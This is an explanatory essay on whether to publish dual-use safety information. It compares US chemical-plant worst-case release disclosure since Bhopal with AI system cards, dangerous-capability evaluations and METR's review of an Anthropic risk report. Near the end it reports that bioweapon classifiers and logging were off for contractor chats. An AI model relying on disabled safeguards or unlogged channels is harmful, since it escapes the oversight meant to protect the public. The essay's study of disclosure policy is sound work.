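# Publishing or Withholding Security-Sensitive Safety Information: From Chemical Accident Plans to AI Evaluations and System Cards

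## What is security-sensitive safety information?

Security-sensitive safety information, also called dual-use safety information, is information that people produce to prevent or limit harm but that could also help someone cause it. Emergency plans, security audits and safety tests of artificial intelligence (AI) models often contain some, and whoever holds these documents has to decide how much to release and to whom.

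A chemical plant in the United States that stores a large amount of a toxic gas such as chlorine has to estimate how far the gas could travel in a worst-case release and how many people live within that distance. The estimate is part of the plant's off-site consequence analysis. Families nearby can use it to learn whether their home or their children's school is within that distance. Fire services can use it to plan evacuations, regulators can press the plants with the largest figures to store less, and researchers can compare sites. But someone who wanted to kill a lot of people could use the same figures to pick a plant to attack.

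AI developers face a similar choice about biology. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two new models. OpenAI rated both models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to Infobae's news report *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). High is a level on OpenAI's own scale of dangerous abilities. In the card for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set the threshold at a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". SecureBio is an external evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of the larger model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions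 about research and laboratory work, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

People whom a misused model could hurt have an interest in knowing the test result. Regulators need it to judge whether the protections around the model are strong enough, and other scientists need the details to judge whether the test measures anything important. But someone with a harmful project also learns from it which model is worth trying to trick.

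The plant's estimate helps an attacker choose a target, and the model's score of 61% helps an attacker choose a tool, though people disagree about how useful that help is. Neither document gives instructions for an attack, since the estimate doesn't explain how to breach a tank and the score contains no virology.

### Information hazards

The general term for this kind of danger, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information that could do harm, or enable someone to do harm, spreads or might spread. The paper leaves out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious.

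Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises from pointing people to a harmful possibility, even one that is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the ones that work, so anything that narrows the search saves him effort. The better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to him. The plant's accident estimate and the virology score both fit this description fairly well.

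Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Redacting one paragraph of an otherwise open report could have that effect.

His paper catalogues these harms, but he declined to estimate how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling a passage an information hazard therefore identifies a harm that publishing it could cause, which still has to be weighed against the benefit.

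### Evaluations, system cards and risk reports

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies as evaluations for biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't.

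Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. Suppose 5 in 100 beginners could finish a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 could finish it if they also had the model. The uplift would be ten percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. A benchmark score is weaker evidence of danger because it measures what the model can answer, but not what a beginner could do with the answers or could have found without the model. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice to that degree, and called the rating a precaution.

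How much a result matters depends on the threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. An AI model's ability to explain basic techniques is a serious concern if the threat is a lone amateur, but much less so if it is a state laboratory staffed by virologists. The importance of a result also depends on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or a user from obtaining it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, run separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and restrict who may use the more permissive versions.

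A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI introduces its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and mitigate the model's risks. System cards are long, and much of their content is not especially sensitive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts assessing dangerous capabilities on page 71, after covering how well the model answers health questions, how honest it is with users and how easily its reasoning can be monitored.

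A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose, including models it uses only internally. A system card normally accompanies a product, but the two kinds of document can overlap. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, for example, has a section on the company's internal use of the models.

Redaction means removing a passage from the public version of a document that exists in full elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum recommends, for example, that developers publish one sample question from a benchmark and remove hazardous details such as the name of the virus. Someone with access to the full version could compare it with the public one and judge whether the cut was reasonable, but this is impossible if the developer never wrote up the test.

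Sometimes the design of a test leaves less to redact. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of three "benign proxy organisms". A developer can describe work on harmless stand-ins with less worry than work on a pathogen.

Other details are withheld only temporarily. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One flaw let a malicious app reach private data on a popular mobile operating system. Infobae did not name the system because disclosure of the flaws was still under way. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, security researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then publish it after a fix or a deadline.

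### Reasons for withholding

An organisation may have several reasons for keeping a passage back, and protecting the public is only one of them.

The chemical and virology examples suggest public security as the reason for withholding information. The fear is that a terrorist, a criminal or a disturbed individual could use it to harm members of the public.

National security concerns a state and its rivals. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for the risk that an enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. His main example is military research, in which a country pays to develop a weapon and then faces a copy of it in battle. The two kinds of security overlap, since a foreign government might also want to attack a chemical plant. But a state may want to hide its laboratories' capabilities even when secrecy would not make residents any safer.

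Trade secrets protect a firm from its competitors. A developer's account of how it trained a model, or how it got the best performance out of it in a test, may be very valuable to another developer. Bostrom calls the risk of a competitor getting such information an intellectual property hazard, and classes it as an adversarial risk, along with enemy hazard.

Safety information can also create legal exposure. If a plant operator records that a valve keeps failing, or a developer records a worrying test result and launches anyway, a court may read the record after an accident. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal whose whereabouts reach the police. This is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view, but the arrest may be a good thing, and Bostrom would not then count it as a risk. A company that fears a well-founded lawsuit is in much the same position.

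Avoiding embarrassment is the simplest motive for withholding information, and probably the one organisations are least likely to admit to, but it sometimes deserves weight. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee that found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts. Safety staff might also write more guardedly if they expect every sentence to become public. That would be a reason to protect some internal discussion, but hardly to hide a bad test result.

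AI evaluators also have a reason to withhold test material that isn't dangerous. If they publish their questions, later models may train on them, and a high score then shows only that the test was in the model's training data. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development, therefore advises evaluators to hold back part of their test sets, whether or not the content is dangerous. In one of the tests that Turner describes, OpenAI used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Publishing those results would spoil the test and might pre-empt the academics' own papers, even if every result were harmless.

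These reasons need to be separated because a single redaction can serve several at once. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep private the specific data that made a model better at a biology benchmark, citing misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards in the same sentence. All three concerns may be real, but a reader who sees only the gap can't tell which of them led to the redaction, and would presumably accept a loss of public information more readily to stop a pandemic than to protect a market position. The phrase "information hazard" doesn't help much, since Bostrom uses it for information that could help a competitor or embarrass someone as well as information that could help a murderer. Of the motives above, public security is a safety reason, national security is one some of the time, and the validity of tests is one indirectly, because bad measurements lead to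 bad decisions about safeguards. Trade secrets, legal exposure and embarrassment are not safety reasons, even where the law protects them.

One way to tell why a developer is withholding a passage is to ask who could still read it. If the developer is worried only about misuse, it could show the passage to a vetted safety team at a competing company, and the Forum counts other developers among the trusted readers of some sensitive material. If it is protecting a trade secret, it would keep the passage from competitors but could show it to a regulator bound to confidentiality. If it is worried about legal exposure, it would want to keep the passage from the regulator. A developer that refuses to show a passage even to a government specialist in biological weapons is unlikely to be acting on public security alone, although each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

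### Publishing facts about a model and releasing the model

Deciding whether to publish a document about a model is separate from deciding who may use the model, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has been on the company's public website since 30 October 2026, but the model it describes, which is for biology and drug development, is available only to organisations that OpenAI approves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. These refusal rates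 are public even though very few people can use GPT-Rosalind-6.

SecureBio went further and published results for a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards and that OpenAI never released. The virology score of about 61% also came from a variant with the biological classifiers off, and it excludes questions the model refused. The score measures the model's knowledge, and a customer using the model with full safeguards would get less information from it.

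Giving people access to a model and publishing findings about it pose different risks. A person with access to a capable model can ask it follow-up questions and have it correct their mistakes, which they can't do with a table of scores. A developer can also tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw the model, but it can't make published findings or weights secret again.

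An argument against releasing a model therefore does not by itself justify hiding its test results. It may even be a reason to publish them, since outsiders could then see why the developer held the model back. A developer can also release a powerful model with very little documentation, which gives attackers the tool without warning others of the risks.

There are three broad positions on publishing these documents. One is to publish unless someone can show that a passage would do harm. Another is to withhold unless someone can show that publication is safe. The third is tiered disclosure, which gives different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted experts, and to the developer or government. Tiered disclosure still needs a rule for doubtful cases, and its advocates disagree about what that rule should be. ISED and the Frontier Model Forum both sort readers into three groups, but ISED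 starts from maximum transparency, while the Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that no hazard will follow.

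## What happened when emergency-planning information was published?

The United States has used tiered disclosure for chemical plants' worst-case accident estimates since 2000. The public can read the estimates on paper in a government reading room, but the government doesn't post them online. This arrangement came out of a dispute in the late 1990s, when Congress ordered separate assessments of the danger of posting the estimates and the benefit of disclosing them.

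### From Bhopal to the accident plans

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic methyl isocyanate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000), puts the toll at more than 3,000 deaths and more than 100,000 injuries. The next year a release from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, put 134 people from the surrounding area in hospital.

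Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Communities had to form local emergency planning committees, and plants had to give those committees and local fire departments an inventory of their hazardous chemicals. The law did nothing to prevent accidents, and serious ones continued, so in 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the most dangerous plants to send EPA a risk management plan. The plan covers the plant's accident history, its prevention and emergency programmes, and its off-site consequence analysis. Congress also required public access to the plans, but didn't say what form it should take.

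For the worst case in the analysis, a plant assumes that it releases the largest amount of a chemical held in any single vessel or pipe, normally in a light wind and very stable air. It may count passive protections, such as a dike around a tank, but not systems that need power or an operator. Besides the distance and the number of residents, the analysis lists the kinds of places within reach, such as schools, hospitals and parks. Plants also describe more likely accidents, but the analysis doesn't estimate the probability of any accident, including the worst case.

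When EPA wrote the detailed rules in 1996, it relied partly on publicity instead of prescribing new safety measures. Many plants already had to follow other accident-prevention rules, so the analysis and the public plan might be their only significant new duties. EPA's approach depended on people reading the plans, which meant that how they were published mattered a good deal.

### The plan to put the scenarios online

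An advisory group of 35 people from government, industry and public interest organisations spent several months considering how to deliver the plans. In June 1997 it agreed unanimously to put most of their contents on the internet, but it couldn't agree about the consequence analyses. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) heard of the idea at a meeting that December and objected along with other security agencies. In November 1998 EPA announced that it would post everything except the consequence analyses.

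EPA had therefore already backed down when two House subcommittees held a hearing on 10 February 1999, published as *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios: A Roadmap for Terrorists* (House Committee on Commerce, 1999). The remaining worry was that anyone could request the records under freedom-of-information law, EPA might have to supply them in electronic form, and the recipient could then post the whole national collection. EPA was looking into a read-only disc that nobody could copy, but the software was still in development.

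Robert Burnham, who ran the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told the subcommittees about a recent plot in Texas. Four members of the Ku Klux Klan had planned to put a bomb on a tank of hydrogen sulphide at a refinery near Dallas, as a diversion while they robbed an armoured car across town. The FBI infiltrated the group and stopped them. A surveillance tape showed two of the plotters discussing the possible deaths of hundreds of residents, including children.

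The plot is good evidence that someone in the United States was willing to attack a chemical site, but weak evidence about the effects of publication, because the plotters picked their target in 1997, two years before the plans were due. Timothy Fields, the EPA official in charge of the programme, knew of only one other case in ten years, in which someone left six pipe bombs near a naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. A congressman suggested that this had been an insurance fraud by the owner of the site. Robert Blitzer, who had held a similar post to Burnham's, replied to this kind of argument that a lack of intelligence "doesn't really mean there isn't a threat out there", which is true but could be said of almost any threat.

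Paul Orum spoke for the Working Group on Community Right-to-Know, which coordinated the work of some 1,500 public interest organisations. He pointed out that the plans left out tank locations, security arrangements and how to cause a release. Someone who wanted to find a dangerous plant could drive past it or use the phone book. He also contrasted the sparse record of sabotage with nearly a million chemical accidents reported over ten years, though many of these were minor.

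Orum's best argument was probably that secrecy leaves the chemicals where they are. A 1992 study had recommended that the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington switch from chlorine to bleach, but in 1999 tank cars of chlorine still arrived every week. If Blue Plains was a terrorist target, Orum argued, replacing the chlorine would protect people better than not talking about it. He thought the prospect of disclosure was already having an effect. In 1997 only a handful of companies signed up for an industry seminar in Cleveland on inherently safer processes, but in 1998, with the plans soon to become public, more than 100 did. He called this evidence anecdotal, and some of those companies may have come just to learn about the new rules.

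Local information caused less disagreement than national information. Burnham accepted that residents needed to know about nearby plants, and he wanted each affected community to decide how to share the details. Orum wanted people to be able to look up plants elsewhere too, because they have relatives in other towns and may move house. He said a resident of Memphis should be able to find out whether a similar plant in Peoria used a safer process.

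### The Act of August 1999

Six months later Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). It exempted the consequence analyses from freedom-of-information requests for one year, and permanently if the government issued rules on access within that year. Before writing the rules, the president had to assess how much posting the analyses on the internet would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much public disclosure would encourage plants to reduce the risk of accidents. The rules then had to minimise accidents, the added risk of crime, and harm to public health. Congress did not say what to do if reducing one of these increased another.

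The Act restricted how officials released the information more than what they could reveal. A fire chief could tell a public meeting how far a local plant's chlorine might travel and how many people lived within that distance. But he couldn't hand out the pages of the plan that contained those figures, or give anyone EPA's database. Officials also couldn't use the figures to publish a state or national ranking of named plants, and those who wilfully disclosed restricted material faced a criminal fine. Companies could still publish their own analyses, and officials could then share those too.

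Other provisions kept some information available. The restrictions didn't cover the plans' executive summaries, which briefly describe possible consequences. Most plants had to hold a public meeting within 180 days, though small businesses could post a summary instead. Qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups, could obtain the full analyses with the plants' names, but couldn't pass them on.

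The Act also stopped EPA from covering most flammable fuels if the only reason was that they could burn or explode. That probably explains part of the gap between the 64,000 plants EPA expected to file plans and the roughly 15,000 that had done so by spring 2000.

### The Justice Department's assessment of the danger

President Clinton assigned the Department of Justice to assess the criminal risk and EPA to assess the safety benefits. Both assessments appeared in April 2000.

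The Department of Justice (2000) argued that terrorists increasingly wanted to kill large numbers of people and that interest in weapons of mass destruction was growing. Chemical and biological weapons were hard to make or obtain, but a full tank of toxic gas near a city could serve as a substitute, and an explosive might be enough to breach it. The department concluded that the risk of an attempt in the foreseeable future was "both real and credible", and that posting the analyses would increase that risk.

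EPA and the Department of Justice presented the evidence in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the rule they proposed after the assessments. Nobody had yet deliberately caused a chemical release from an American industrial plant, but police had twice in the previous two years caught domestic groups plotting to do so. Armies and terrorist groups abroad had caused such releases with bombs.

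The department then considered which parts of an analysis would most help an attacker. It ranked the consequences of a release first: the distance it would travel, the number of residents within that distance, the schools and other public places there, and any map. These details would let someone compare plants and choose the one where a release would do the most damage. The department was less worried about facts that gave a rough idea of how to trigger a release, such as the chemical, the quantity and the type of failure, though it still thought posting them carried an appreciable risk. It was least worried about information on protective equipment, which attackers were unlikely to use or could find elsewhere.

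This ranking made a compromise difficult. The distance and the list of public places are also what a parent would want to know, so cutting only the most dangerous items would make the document much less useful to residents.

The assessment's main weakness is that it doesn't estimate the size of the increase in risk. In *Chemical Plant Security*, a report from Congress's research service, Schierow (2004) called the published analyses of chemical terrorism "speculative and qualitative". She explained that there were few past cases to learn from, that terrorists try to do what nobody expects, and that many changing factors could raise or lower the risk. She judged the near-term risk of death or injury from such attacks to be lower than the risk from accidents, but warned that it might be growing and that the consequences could be severe.

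The foreign examples are weak evidence too. Schierow notes that most of the attempts in the 1990s took place in war zones such as Croatia, where attackers could find a factory without an American database. The department had better grounds for saying that terrorists increasingly sought mass casualties. Seventeen months later, the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed thousands of people, although the hijackers hit no chemical plants.

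### EPA's assessment of the benefit

EPA first considered the harm accidents were already causing. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, the plants that had to file plans reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300, and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter. Direct damage to the plants came to more than $1 billion, and lost business cost another two to four times that amount. Almost 80% of the accidents happened at plants that already had to follow a federal worker-safety standard, so EPA thought more regulation of the same kind might not be enough.

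It then looked at how often people sought information about chemicals. Anyone could already ask a local emergency planning committee for records of the hazardous chemicals at a plant. The country's roughly 3,200 committees held records on about 560,000 sites and together received about 3,500 requests a year, or roughly one per committee. People were at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on Scorecard, a website run by the campaign group Environmental Defense. Scorecard ranked plants and explained the health effects of their emissions. It drew more than half a million page views a month, while another site with the raw emissions data drew 240,000 searches a year.

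Even personal invitations did little to bring people to the public meetings that the 1999 Act required. Companies had more success when they took the information to places where people already went, such as a shopping mall. EPA also reported that many local officials were unwilling to obtain or discuss the analyses because they feared the Act's penalties.

EPA concluded that disclosure would probably significantly reduce the number and severity of accidents. It reasoned that people who learned about the worst case would take more interest in chemical safety, compare plants and put pressure on the less safe ones, and that companies would respond.

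But EPA had no direct evidence for the last step, because nobody had yet published the analyses on a large scale. It relied mainly on an analogy with the national register of toxic emissions, and admitted that it couldn't put a number on the effect. A plant can measure its routine emissions and report a lower figure each year, but serious accidents are rare, so it may spend a lot on preventing them without its neighbours seeing any difference. Page views are not a count of searches, and website visits show that people were interested in the data, not that any plant became safer.

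EPA, too, had an interest in finding that publicity worked, because its 1996 rules relied on it. In its assessment, EPA claimed "a broad consensus" that publishing the emissions register had led industry to act. Nine days later, in their joint proposal, EPA and the Justice Department wrote only that publication "appears to have spurred action".

The two assessments are hard to compare because they measured different things. EPA counted accidents that happened several hundred times a year and together killed an average of fewer than seven people a year. The Justice Department was worried about an attack that had never happened in the country but might kill thousands. Neither assessment gave a figure for the probability of such an attack, and someone who puts it at 1% a year will judge the trade-off very differently from someone who puts it at one in a million.

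### Why a database can be more dangerous than paper

Both agencies accepted that a skilled person could work out much of the information from public sources. The Justice Department still thought a national database would be dangerous, because a collection of facts can help an attacker in ways that the separate facts don't (the aggregation argument).

Someone who reads the plan for one plant in Ohio might learn that 40,000 people live within reach of its worst-case release, but not whether the plant is among the most dangerous in the country. With a searchable database, which the department called "one-stop shopping" for targets, he could sort 15,000 plants by the number of people at risk and find out in seconds.

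Online access would also have let people search from another continent without leaving a record, whereas someone who asks a local official for a document has to appear in person and may have to explain himself. The department thought this anonymity mattered as much as the content, and that criminals would avoid a system that identified them. The database would also have saved an attacker from having to estimate consequences himself, which takes some technical skill. Once someone had copied it, the government couldn't get it back. The department worried about paper for the same reason, since a reader could take a photocopy home, scan it and post it online.

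The argument applies to some attackers more than others. The Texas plotters wanted a diversion near a particular robbery, so a ranking of plants across the country would have been little use to them. According to Orum, members of EPA's advisory group had agreed that professional terrorists were "savvy enough" to get this sort of data without the internet. The database would have been most useful to someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, didn't mind where, and lacked the skill or patience to do the research. Such people may exist, but neither the hearing nor the assessments identified one who had been held back by a lack of data.

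Aggregation also helps the public. A resident can't tell whether a local plant is unusually dangerous without figures for similar plants, and a reporter can't find out which company has the worst sites by reading one plan. EPA's evidence suggested that people used rankings far more readily than raw data. It also suggested that obstacles a determined attacker could get past would deter the public. EPA thought that motivated and skilled people could estimate the consequences of a release "with relative ease" from existing sources, but that most of the public would never try.

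### The reading rooms

The government issued its final rule in August 2000. EPA and the Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a fact sheet named after the Act, explains the rule. At least 50 federal reading rooms across the country would hold paper copies of the consequence analyses. Visitors could see the analyses for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the United States, as well as those for all plants that could affect the area where they lived or worked. They had to show photo identification and sign in, and could take handwritten notes but not photocopy or remove the documents.

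The monthly limit was a response to the aggregation argument. At ten plans a month, one person would need 125 years to read 15,000 of them. A group could go faster, but each member would have to show identification, and someone would have to type up the notes.

EPA would put the rest of each plan online, except the parts of the analysis that "might significantly assist someone in targeting a chemical facility". It would also run a look-up called the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System. People could enter the address of a home or school and find out whether a release from any plant might reach it, but not which plant.

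This gave residents some access, but the process was slow. A parent who learned that a school might be at risk would have to contact an agency to find out which plants were responsible, then find a reading room, in some cases book at least three days ahead, and copy the figures out by hand. Local committees and fire departments were allowed, but not required, to show people the analyses for nearby plants, which would save them the trip. EPA had just found that people rarely asked for paper records even when a local committee held them.

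Neither side got what it asked for at the hearing. Orum wanted full disclosure and national comparisons. The chemical industry's witness wanted EPA to also keep the quantities of chemicals at each plant offline, even in parts of the plan outside the consequence analysis. The industry also wanted requests for local information to go through the local committee or the plant itself, but the rule let anyone read about plants anywhere.

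The compromise addressed both assessments by giving residents a way to find out about their own area while making it hard to compile a list of targets. But it reduced the risk by making the analyses inconvenient to read, even though EPA expected the safety benefit to come from easy access.

### The gap in plant security

Orum warned in 1999 that the government might identify a terrorist threat, restrict the information, and then do nothing about the plants. By 2003 he looked largely right. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the plants' security after the 2001 attacks. *Homeland Security* (2003) found that no federal law explicitly required chemical plants to assess their vulnerability to attack or to protect themselves against one. Nobody had comprehensively assessed their security either. The 1999 Act required the Justice Department to report on the plants'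 vulnerability by August 2002, but the department had still produced only an interim report on 11 plants.

The industry had done some security work voluntarily. The American Chemistry Council, its main trade association, required its members to assess and improve their security, but those members owned or operated only about 7% of the plants that had to file plans.

GAO also published totals from the worst-case estimates. According to EPA's data, 123 plants could each put more than a million people at risk of exposure to a cloud of toxic gas. About 700 could each threaten at least 100,000 people, and about 3,000 at least 10,000. These figures count people living within the maximum distance, not predicted deaths. The Justice Department had noted that many of those people might not be affected.

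GAO cited these totals when it publicly argued for new security laws, but it didn't name the 123 plants. Congress could see from the totals how large the problem was, and an attacker would get very little help from them in choosing a target. But families couldn't find out from them whether they lived near one of the plants, nor could voters learn which companies to press for changes.

### Online access in 2025 and 2026

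On 1 March 2024, EPA launched the Risk Management Program Public Data Tool, a website where people could look up information from the plans. The Lever, a news outlet, reported in *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025) that EPA shut it down late on a Friday in April 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists demanded its removal. Environmental Health News reported in *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* that the site covered nearly 12,000 plants and that the American Chemistry Council was among the groups that had asked EPA to remove it on security grounds.

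A letter from the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), which campaigned for the removed website's return, points out that EPA had left the consequence analyses and any rankings based on them off the site, as the 1999 Act required. EPA had therefore withdrawn material that the government had been willing to put online in 2000, when it wrote its rules knowing about the Justice Department's warning.

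In February 2026 EPA proposed new rules for the whole programme. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, they would restore public access through the tool to everything except the consequence analyses. They would also end some of the plants' duties to inform the public. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported tighter limits in its comment on the proposal. It argued that too much transparency could help terrorists, criminals and hostile states decide which infrastructure to attack. The Justice Department had made a similar argument in 2000.

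Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, criticised EPA for relying on the Justice Department's assessment, which was 26 years old. They wrote for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network that promotes public access to environmental information. They quoted EPA's statement in the proposal that it was "not aware of any new data showing a correlation" between releasing sensitive plan data and increased crime or deliberate releases. They also cited a study that found no terrorist event in North American process industries since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines.

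This record is evidence against any claim that the information already online was causing attacks. It is weaker evidence about the consequence analyses, because the government never put them in a public database. Supporters of the reading rooms could argue that the restrictions helped prevent attacks, while opponents could argue that nobody was planning any, and the record is consistent with both explanations.

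Chernila and Pacenza also thought EPA's position was inconsistent. When EPA discussed information, it stressed how catastrophic an attack on a plant would be, yet it proposed relaxing the safety requirements that might limit the damage. They didn't think cost was a good reason to change the information requirements either. EPA estimated that these requirements cost $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza calculated was about $1,112 per plant.

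Some of their claims go too far. They say that removing a refinery's plan from the internet left neighbours and emergency crews without access to it when the refinery, in Port Arthur, Texas, exploded in March 2026. The crews should still have had access, since the 1999 Act lets emergency officials see the analyses for their official work. Neighbours could still have gone to a reading room, though that would have been little use on the day of the explosion.

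EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* page, last updated in July 2026, says the tool is offline while the agency evaluates and changes it. The reading rooms and the address look-up are still available, and people can request some parts of the plans under freedom-of-information law.

Other organisations have kept at least some of the information publicly available online since EPA closed its own site. EDGI's *Risk Management Plans* is a searchable archive of material the group collected in late 2024, before the closure. The Society of Environmental Journalists directs reporters to another version, from the volunteer-run Data Liberation Project, with data up to the end of 2025. Someone looking for a target could find these copies as easily as a reporter could. Residents who would have looked only on EPA's website are the most likely to miss the information.

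## What does publication do for safety?

Publishing a safety document can prevent harm in four ways: outsiders may find mistakes in it, the firm may behave better because people are watching, those at risk may prepare, and other researchers may repeat and improve the tests. EPA's case for publishing the accident estimates in 2000 rested mostly on public pressure, and the agency had to support that argument with an analogy. Publication doesn't guarantee any of these benefits, because they all depend on what people do after reading the document.

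### Outsiders find errors

Outsiders can find errors only if a firm publishes its reasoning as well as its conclusion. Someone with the right skills then has to read the reasoning closely enough to spot a flaw, and the firm has to correct the flaw, or at least readers have to discount the claim.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace computer security's argument against relying on secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. They concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but object that owners come to rely on secrecy while the flaws remain for someone else to find. They also repeat the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open software is safer only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

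Some of the corrections that follow publication are small. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. One threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either gains in what models can do or researchers' productivity. Within six weeks, Anthropic clarified that it meant gains in what models can do.

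A more serious case involved Anthropic's risk report of the same month, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could advance AI or weapons faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic's automated tests were no longer much help in ruling this out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, and Anthropic had treated only scores below 0.6 as showing that a model fell short of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

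METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, judged in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest answer on Anthropic's staff questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. The questionnaire's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people first gave other answers, and Anthropic went back to them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things well, because its own experiments had found people poor at estimating how AI affects their work.

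METR objected to the wider argument because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, and a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. METR also objected that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, and it was probably right, even though the argument it reviewed was bad. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

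METR raised nine objections across the two versions of its review and called five of them significant. A careful member of the public could have raised six of the nine, including four of the significant ones, from public documents. The risk report gave the sample size and the 50% threshold, and readers could see the gap between full automation and acceleration in its text. The five changed answers appeared in the model's system card, though not in the risk report. But only someone with the confidential material could have discovered that an answer was miscounted, that the questionnaire's wording was leading, or that it had asked about "modest" improvements, a word the report dropped. The confidential material also included evidence that made METR think the risk was lower.

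METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and restore the missing word. METR sent its draft objections on 25 March, and Anthropic's next survey appeared afterwards in the system card for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. This time Anthropic asked 18 people and published the dissent. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' more work. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, but didn't do so. METR's comments may have prompted the change, although Anthropic could have made it anyway.

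The same card shows a possible limit to this kind of checking. Anthropic's main reason for thinking the new model fell short was a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". Outsiders can't check a judgement like this, and companies will probably rely on such judgements more as models become too capable for the formal tests.

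Readers also cannot check whether a stated fact is true. In February Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among the protections on Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those classifiers did not run before April 2026 on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Readers could not have learned this from the February report, and it became known because Anthropic disclosed it later.

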